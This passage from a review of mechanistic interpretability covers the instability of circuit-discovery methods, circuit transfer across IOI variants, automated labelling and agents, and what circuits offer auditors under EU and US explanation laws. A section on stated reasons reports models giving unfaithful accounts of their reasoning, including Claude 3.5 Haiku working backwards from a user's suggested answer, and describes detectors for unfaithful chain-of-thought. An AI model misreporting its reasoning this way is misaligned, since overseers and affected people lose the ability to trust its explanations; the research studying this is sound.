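Small changes within one method can produce a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed two settings of EAP-IG on the Greater-Than task in an instruction-tuned Llama model, and the resulting circuit had an overlap of 0.086 with the typical one. Chen and colleagues found that edge attribution patching (EAP) gave different IOI circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts. They also ran ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 with the heads of each layer in different orders.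 The circuits had about 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

Researchers can reduce some of this instability. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, a method related to EAP-IG. Its circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's and at least as stable across new samples of prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that edges selected for every type of input recurred across samples much more reliably than edges selected for only one type. Selecting edges that recur can therefore help researchers discard noise, but it also favours the edges that are least specific to one type of input.

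### Testing an IOI circuit on other sentences

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. For IOI, they changed the order of the names, added a third person or an extra sentence, used the passive voice, or replaced the names with letters ("Person X gave a drink to Person"). They used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the edges for each version and measured its faithfulness on the other versions.

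The change from names to letters caused problems in all three models. The Qwen and Llama models in the table are instruction-tuned.

| Model | Name prompts: circuit found on names | Name prompts: circuit found on letters | Letter prompts: circuit found on letters | Letter prompts: circuit found on names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 73% | 60% | 83% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 66% | 84% | 76% |
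| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 79% | 92% | 78% |

Some circuits transferred between versions of a task in only one direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit found on sentences with three people scored 98% on those sentences and 98% on sentences with two people, where it did better than the circuit found on two-person sentences. The two-person circuit scored only 57% on three-person sentences. To handle the harder three-person sentences, the model may use everything it uses for two-person sentences and more.

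Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions across IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and questions about which object is in which box. They counted a transfer as a failure if the score fell short by more than the choice of test prompts would explain. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. For IOI alone, the numbers were 3, 14 and 4. Sequence circuits always transferred, so changing the prompts does not always change the mechanism.

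Some of the failures are small, and the threshold did not allow for variation in the search itself. When the researchers ran the search separately on two halves of the same version's prompts, the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. The circuits that failed in both directions seem to differ more than chance variation would explain, but the many one-way failures are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms.

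### Grouping prompts before tracing

A circuit can have a high average score even if it mixes different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by searching Llama-3.1-8B for a single circuit using prompts from two unrelated tasks.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on questions about boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92% | −17% |
| Questions about boxes | 12% | 60% |
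| Half of each | 92% | 70% |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, though neither of the separate circuits worked on the other task. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for boxes and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism. With EAP instead of EAP-IG, however, the mixed circuit scored 71% on addition and only 8% on boxes.

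The separate circuits' poor results on each other's task and the low specificity that Li and Subramani found can both be true, because the studies intervened on different things. Li and Subramani removed whole heads and MLP blocks, while Rai and colleagues kept selected edges and disabled the rest. Two tasks can depend on the same parts but connect them in different ways.

To avoid mixing mechanisms, Rai and colleagues group the prompts before looking for circuits.

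1. Score every edge on each prompt separately with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each prompt's list of marked edges into 20 numbers.
4. Group the prompts whose numbers are similar, using a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Find a circuit for each group.

In GPT-2 small, this method divided a mixture of IOI and sequence prompts into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. For the seven pairs of versions whose circuits had not transferred in either direction, the groups matched the versions closely, and for four of these pairs each group's circuit clearly worked on one version and not the other. For the remaining 129 pairs, the results were not consistently better than those from random groups.

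When the researchers separated versions of one task, they also told the algorithm how many groups to form, a number nobody would know in practice. They treat the groups as hypotheses about the model. The grouping depends on EAP-IG's scores, so a different scoring method might divide the same prompts differently. It is also unclear how to assign a new prompt to a group.

### Explaining a single decision

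A task-level circuit may not describe the case someone wants explained. Rai and colleagues found one IOI circuit in GPT-2 small using prompts with both orders of names. It scored 73% on a mixed test set, but 76% when the name that occurs twice came first and only 40% when the correct answer came first, so the 73% would mislead someone asking about a sentence of the second kind. That order is also harder to capture, since the circuit found on it alone scored only 59%.

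Tracing a separate circuit for each prompt may show why the order matters. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced what made each attention head attend to a particular word. They split the head's input into signals from earlier parts of the model and removed the most influential ones until the head's attention to that word fell below a threshold. They then worked backwards through the parts that sent those signals. The method needs one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

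In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups by the order of the names. Both groups used the same Name Mover Head, but it received different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the Name Mover Head used that mark. When the right name comes first, this can't work, and the head used more general cues about sentence structure instead. A diagram that shows only which heads took part would not show this difference.

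A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive but not conclusive. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the descriptions fitted the texts that activated the signal better than they fitted random texts. The tracing stops at MLP blocks, so it doesn't show how a block produced its signal.

Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence on order. The three edges of their smallest IOI circuit in GPT-2 seemed essential, because removing them from the other circuits they had found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that excluded them found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when they searched on each order separately, they found small circuits that worked well without any of the three. So edges that a circuit needs for the whole task may not be needed to explain a particular prompt.

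A circuit traced on a single prompt avoids averaging over different mechanisms, but it supports no general claim. If a circuit for "Is Lyon in France?" runs through a feature for French cities, that is evidence about this question only. The model might use other parts for "Lyon is a French city, isn't it?" The query circuits that Wu and Barez traced changed in this way with the wording used to find them. To claim that the model usually answers this way, researchers have to trace other questions or test the circuit on them.

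Tests on other prompts also have to vary the right features. Franco and colleagues used prompts with both orders of the names and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits depended on the order and hardly at all on the wording, while in Pythia-160M they depended mainly on the wording. A researcher who tested GPT-2 small by varying only the wording would have concluded that one circuit covers the whole task.

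## What can a circuit tell someone outside the laboratory?

An auditor, a regulator or a person affected by a decision can learn from a circuit some of the steps a model took on a particular prompt. Sometimes a circuit can also show that the model's own account of its reasoning is false. It is less useful as the kind of explanation that laws on automated decisions require, because those laws mainly concern the facts of a person's case and how those facts affected the outcome. Outsiders also usually see only a diagram or a sentence that somebody made from the circuit, and each step in making it can leave something out.

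### From a circuit to a sentence

A researcher using the invented attribution graph for "Is Lyon in France?" might tell the public that the model said yes because it recognised Lyon as a French city. This explanation is true but incomplete. It omits a general tendency to agree, which had slightly more influence on the output, and the early error node, without which most of the preference for "yes" would disappear.

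| Step | What it can leave out | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an example | Prompts on which tracing explained little | A list of every prompt the researchers tried |
| Pruning the graph | Weak influences and error nodes | The full graph |
| Labelling the parts | Other things that activate them | Their activity on other texts |
| Grouping the parts | Differences between members of a group | The list of members, and a way to change them in the model |
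| Writing a sentence | The size of each influence, and competing influences | The labelled diagram |

The choice of example is the hardest step to check. Lindsey and colleagues reported that only about a quarter of their attempts were satisfying, but if a company published only its clearest graphs, readers could not tell how many other attempts had failed. Anyone can repeat the later steps on an open model that has a published transcoder. On a commercial model, only the developer can see the internal activity, so a regulator or an applicant has to trust the developer or obtain access.

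Labels can be wrong even when researchers are careful. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was active on the word "is" in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. On that prompt alone, it looked like a detector for "is". On other prompts it also responded to "the" and "as", and all these words came just before "capital". Birardi and Paulo therefore labelled it as promoting the word "capital".

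Researchers often label a neuron by reading short passages in which it is most active. Arora and colleagues tested how much of the cause of a neuron's activity such passages contain in Llama 3.1 8B. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the cause lay further back in the text, where someone reading a short passage would miss it.

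### Six attention heads in plain words

Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, automated the last step, turning a circuit into a written explanation. Mahale tested this on the two-name task (IOI) in GPT-2 small, using 50 prompts made from 25 pairs of names and two sentence templates. Swapping the names' positions changed the average logit difference from 3.36 to −3.53. Mahale then ran the model on the swapped prompts, restored one attention head at a time to its value on the original prompt, and kept the six heads that recovered the most of the change. The strongest, a Name Mover in layer 9, recovered 17.4%, and the six separate effects add up to 61.4%.

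A language model turned these results into sentences. For the prompt about Mary and John, it wrote that GPT-2 predicts "Mary" because the Name Mover gives Mary 66.5% of its attention and John only 7.0%, which identifies Mary as the recipient. This explanation describes one head's attention but not what causes it. It omits two of the six heads, the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name.

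Mahale took the heads' roles from the published circuit but mislabeled at least one head. Mahale lists the first head in layer 10 as a Backup Name Mover, whereas Wang and colleagues counted it among their three main Name Movers. A reader who saw only the finished sentence could not catch this error.

Mahale scored the explanations on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness (called necessity above) is the share of the logit difference that disappears when the named heads are ablated. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is.

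| How the six heads were chosen | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| At random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
| By their attention patterns | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |

Removing six random heads did slightly more damage than removing the six heads in the explanation, and the combined scores were almost the same. Mahale may be right to attribute the low comprehensiveness to backup heads, but the test gives no evidence that these six heads matter more than any others.

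The perfect sufficiency score is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Mahale calculated it by adding up the six heads' separate contributions and dividing the total by the model's logit difference. The result was exactly 100% on all 50 prompts, which suggests that the calculation caps the score at 100% even when the contributions add up to more. An outsider who read that the heads "fully account for" the answer would probably think that GPT-2 could do the task with these heads alone, which nobody had tested.

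Mahale also compared the language model's sentences with those from a fixed template, and reports quality scores of 99% for the model and 60% for the template. Each sentence gets a point for each of five things: naming specific heads, giving percentages, stating the prediction, and mentioning each of the two names. Accuracy isn't scored, so a sentence that wrongly gave John 66.5% of the attention and Mary 7.0% would score as well as a correct one. The template scored lower because it gave no percentages and left out John's name. The measure therefore rewards technical detail, which may make an explanation more convincing whether or not it is right.

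Confidence was also almost uncorrelated with comprehensiveness (0.009), and Mahale concludes that users can't judge an explanation by the model's confidence. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. With 50 prompts, a true correlation of up to about 0.3 in either direction could easily produce this result. GPT-2 also answered every prompt correctly, so the test had no wrong answers to compare.

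Every sentence drew on the same six heads, although the model may rely on different ones for different prompts. On about a third of the prompts, removing the six reduced the logit difference by less than 15%. A head outside the six was among the top contributors in 82% of the failures, but adding it to the explanation lowered the combined score to 34.4%. Mahale warns that presenting such explanations without the 22% figure could make users overconfident, but did not test the sentences on readers.

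### Checking automated labels

An experienced researcher can take about two hours to read one attribution graph, according to Birardi and Paulo. Automation would let auditors examine far more decisions, but someone still has to check the labels on a circuit's parts. Researchers have tried checking them in three ways: using a label to predict what a part does, changing the part to see whether the model responds as the label implies, and comparing labels with a known mechanism.

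ADAG, Arora and colleagues' method for grouping and describing neurons, relies mainly on prediction as a test. Its descriptions did better than an expert's, but the researchers had generated 20 for each group and kept the one that scored best. They also chose the number of groups by hand.

They then ran a stronger check by changing the groups in the original model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. When they switched off the group that ADAG had labelled "Dallas Texas", that probability fell to 52.7% and the probability of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off a group labelled as promoting the first token of a capital city made the model answer "Texas" instead. Both results fit the labels. Most of the 64 groups had little effect when switched off alone, so this check provides little evidence about whether their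 labels are right.

Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, tests each feature on a few purpose-written prompts and labels it using fixed rules, so a critic can trace any label to the rule that produced it. To test the labels on Gemma-2-2B, they suppressed the features for one state and its capital, strengthened those for another, and checked whether the model named the second capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. In similar tests, the success rate was 77.8% for books and their authors, 41.7% for companies and their founders, and 18.9% for paintings and their painters. Using random features with the same distribution over layers succeeded in at most 7.6% of cases.

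These are best-case results, because Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of features and several strengths for each pair and counted a success if any of them worked. They searched the random features in a similar way, so the large gap still supports the labels. But the strengthened features were often several times more active than normal. The test shows that the groups can redirect an answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model's answers depend on them without intervention.

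In three of the four subject areas, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, although they rarely produced the intended new one. An outsider who hears only that the model stopped saying "Austin" when researchers removed its "Texas" features might therefore be misled, because removing unrelated features could have had the same effect.

In the comparison with human labels, the automatic groups redirected the answer to Austin for 40 of 49 states, and the groups on a published, hand-labelled graph did so for 38. The features for the 49 other states came from the automatic method in both cases, so this only partly tested the human labels. The hand-labelled graph was much smaller and easier to read, with 21 features in five groups compared with 458 in eight. But it accounted for less of the influence on the output, with a replacement score of 0.30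 compared with 0.53.

For most circuits, nobody knows the correct role of each component, so Khan, Kohli and colleagues built a benchmark from 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, 2026). They identified the roles of all 163 components and tested whether AI agents could work them out. Their agent, HYVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, then writes and runs an experiment to test the proposal. If the experiment refutes the proposal, HYVE tries again, up to three times.

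Khan and colleagues also tested HYVE on 10 components of a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and people judged the agents' descriptions.

| Model running HYVE | Small transformers: right category of role | Small transformers: right overall task | Llama-3-8B: descriptions fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1 of 10 |
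| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | – |

Gemini identified the overall task most often on the small transformers but got seven of the ten Llama components wrong. It often mistook activity that merely correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that success on small artificial circuits may not carry over to ordinary models.

The agents usually proposed sensible roles. Most failures came later, when an experiment did not properly test the proposal or the code did not run. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Newer models may make fewer coding errors. When HYVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its last proposal as a tentative explanation. Unless a report marks these cases, readers can't tell guesses from tested claims.

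An agent can even name the task correctly without testing the circuit. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the transformers to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. It identified the overall task as often as HYVE did with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the transformer. An auditor should therefore ask to see the experiments as well as the explanation.

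### What readers understand

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested ELIA, a web application meant for non-specialists. It displays three kinds of analysis of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One is a circuit graph. A second model generates an explanation in ordinary language from each display.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions about each analysis. Self-described novices with language models averaged 95% correct, intermediate users 98%, and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and conclude that ELIA makes the analyses more accessible to beginners. With so few participants and nearly everyone scoring close to the maximum, the study was very unlikely to detect a difference. Computer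 science students are also not typical of people who receive automated decisions.

In interviews, the main circuit graph often overwhelmed the students. They preferred a view that let them explore a small part at a time, and they often relied on the person running the session for context. A regulator or an applicant who opened the same page alone might understand less.

The questions measured how well the students understood the explanations, not whether they would have noticed a wrong one. ELIA's automatic error check confirmed 96% to 98% of the statements in its circuit explanations. But the check mostly compares the text with the graph, so it can't detect a graph that misrepresents OLMo. The model that writes the explanations also checks their less concrete statements. In one published example, it accepted a sentence about what early layers do partly because this was "a well-established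 general principle", which is not evidence about the prompt being explained.

The graph itself may be the bigger weakness. ELIA's cross-layer transcoder has 512 features per layer and was trained for 1,500 steps, while Anthropic's largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features in total. Eidt and Feldhus found that removing the features ELIA identified changed OLMo's output much more than removing random ones. But readers can't judge the graph from the text, because the explanation can be just as fluent when the graph is crude as when it is detailed.

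### Checking a model's stated reasons

Circuits have a clearer use in testing the reasons models give for their answers. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, the attribution graph had one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. In another case, the model had to do a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, and the user suggested a result. The model wrote out steps leading to that result, but according to the graph, it had worked backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate value that fitted.

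A partial circuit can be enough to refute a model's stated reason. For example, researchers can disprove the claim that the model calculated the cosine by showing that the value came from the user's suggestion, without explaining the rest of the answer. Confirming a stated reason is harder, because the step it describes might appear in the graph and still have little effect on the decision. Failing to find the step doesn't refute the claim, because the step may lie in an error node or in the attention patterns.

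Bhan and colleagues looked for stated steps on a larger scale, using questions that require a middle step the question doesn't name. In one example, the model answered correctly and its explanation gave the linguist Morris Halle as the middle step, but the researchers' detector found Noam Chomsky in the model's internal activity. Among correct answers, the detector found the stated step in 48.4% of cases for Gemma-2-2B, 51.1% for Mistral-7B and 60.8% for Gemma-2-9B. For Gemma-2-2B, it found the stated step more often when the answer was wrong (57.6%). For these questions, the researchers counted a step as present if the detector found it in at least one of the places they examined, which does not establish that the model used the step.

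*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for unfaithful reasoning in longer written explanations, applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

1. Split the reasoning into sentences and pick out the most informative tokens in each.
2. Trace a small attribution graph for each sentence from those tokens.
3. Compress each graph into a list of numbers, and make a similar list from the model's internal activity while it processes the sentence.
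4. Measure how far the two sequences of lists differ, and flag the reasoning as unfaithful if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The detector was right in 69% to 78% of cases on four sets of questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology. A language model that judged only the written text was right in 53% to 74%. The circuits therefore seem to add information, but the detector would still make many mistakes in an audit. If 200 of 1,000 explanations were unfaithful and the detector were right 78% of the time on both kinds, it would flag 156 unfaithful explanations and 176 faithful ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

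Shen and colleagues trained and tested the detector on labels from human annotators, who looked for signs such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance. The annotators had no independent record of what the model had computed. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with the annotators' judgement of the text, and a detector would score lower for correctly disagreeing with them. The detector also worked less well when it was trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects, or trained on other subjects and tested on mathematics. Its output is a single number, which doesn't show the person affected which part of an explanation is false.

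The same methods can also make a false explanation look authoritative. Suppose a lender prompts a model to explain why it refused a loan, and its output cites the applicant's debts. The lender then finds a feature for debt in the attribution graph and presents it as confirmation. But that feature would probably appear whatever the reason for the refusal, because the application mentions debts. To support the stated reason, the lender would have to show that the decision depended on the debts.

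### The explanations that the law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide, the organisation that used the system owes this explanation, not the company that built it. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New Application Dates High Risk AI System Rules*, so the duty can fall on banks. A bank that uses another company's model may have no access to the model's internal activity, in which case it could not trace a circuit.

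It is unclear whether people can already use this right. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems in areas such as credit until 2 December 2027. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, does not postpone Article 86, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it does postpone the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, and without them it is hard to say whom Article 86 covers.

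An older right comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on it in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the person could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into that result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

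In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. The official interpretation of the regulation that implements the Act requires these reasons to be factors the lender actually considered. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough.

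None of these laws requires an account of what happened inside the model. An applicant who learns that features for high debt raised the logit of "deny" still doesn't know whether paying off a loan would have helped. The lender can test this by running the whole model again with a lower debt. If the model then approves the application, the applicant has an understandable reason that someone else can check, at least if the model gives consistent answers. A circuit also doesn't show what happened outside the model, such as whether an employee reviewed its recommendation or a fixed rule overrode it.

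Circuits can help meet the requirement that reasons be the real ones. The reasons a language model gives for a refusal can be plausible but have little to do with its decision. If its attribution graph contains an influential feature for the applicant's neighbourhood, an auditor knows to change the address and run the model again, which provides evidence of whether the neighbourhood mattered. Using a circuit to choose what to test is more promising than treating it as the reason. The early work on fair lending found attention heads that respond to a name or pronoun, and a lender could not put that in a notice.

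Using circuits as evidence in a dispute would be riskier. Different circuits can reproduce the same loan decision, so a lender might present one that uses income while an applicant's expert finds another that uses neighbourhood, and both could have high faithfulness scores. A court would need to know how each side searched for its circuit, and what happened to the model's decision when they changed the income and the neighbourhood in the application itself.

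### What an honest presentation would disclose

An outsider needs enough information to judge how far to rely on a circuit. At a minimum, the people presenting it should disclose:

- which model and version they traced, and on which prompts;
- how many other prompts they tried, and how often tracing failed;
- how they disabled the rest of the model, and how random parts of the same size scored on the same test;
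- what happened to the decision when they removed the circuit;
- how much of the influence came from error nodes and from parts they pruned;
- who or what wrote the labels, and which of them they tested by changing the model;
- whether a different search found a different circuit;
- how the decision changed when they altered the relevant facts in the prompt and ran the whole model again.

Most of this fits in a few sentences. A fuller version of Mahale's explanation might read: "We tested GPT-2 small on 50 sentences of two fixed types, and it chose the right name every time. Restoring any one of six attention heads recovered between 6% and 17% of its preference for that name. Removing all six reduced the preference by 22%, while removing six random heads reduced it by 29%." This is less satisfying than saying that the model chose Mary because one head attended to her name, but it shows how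 little the six heads explain.
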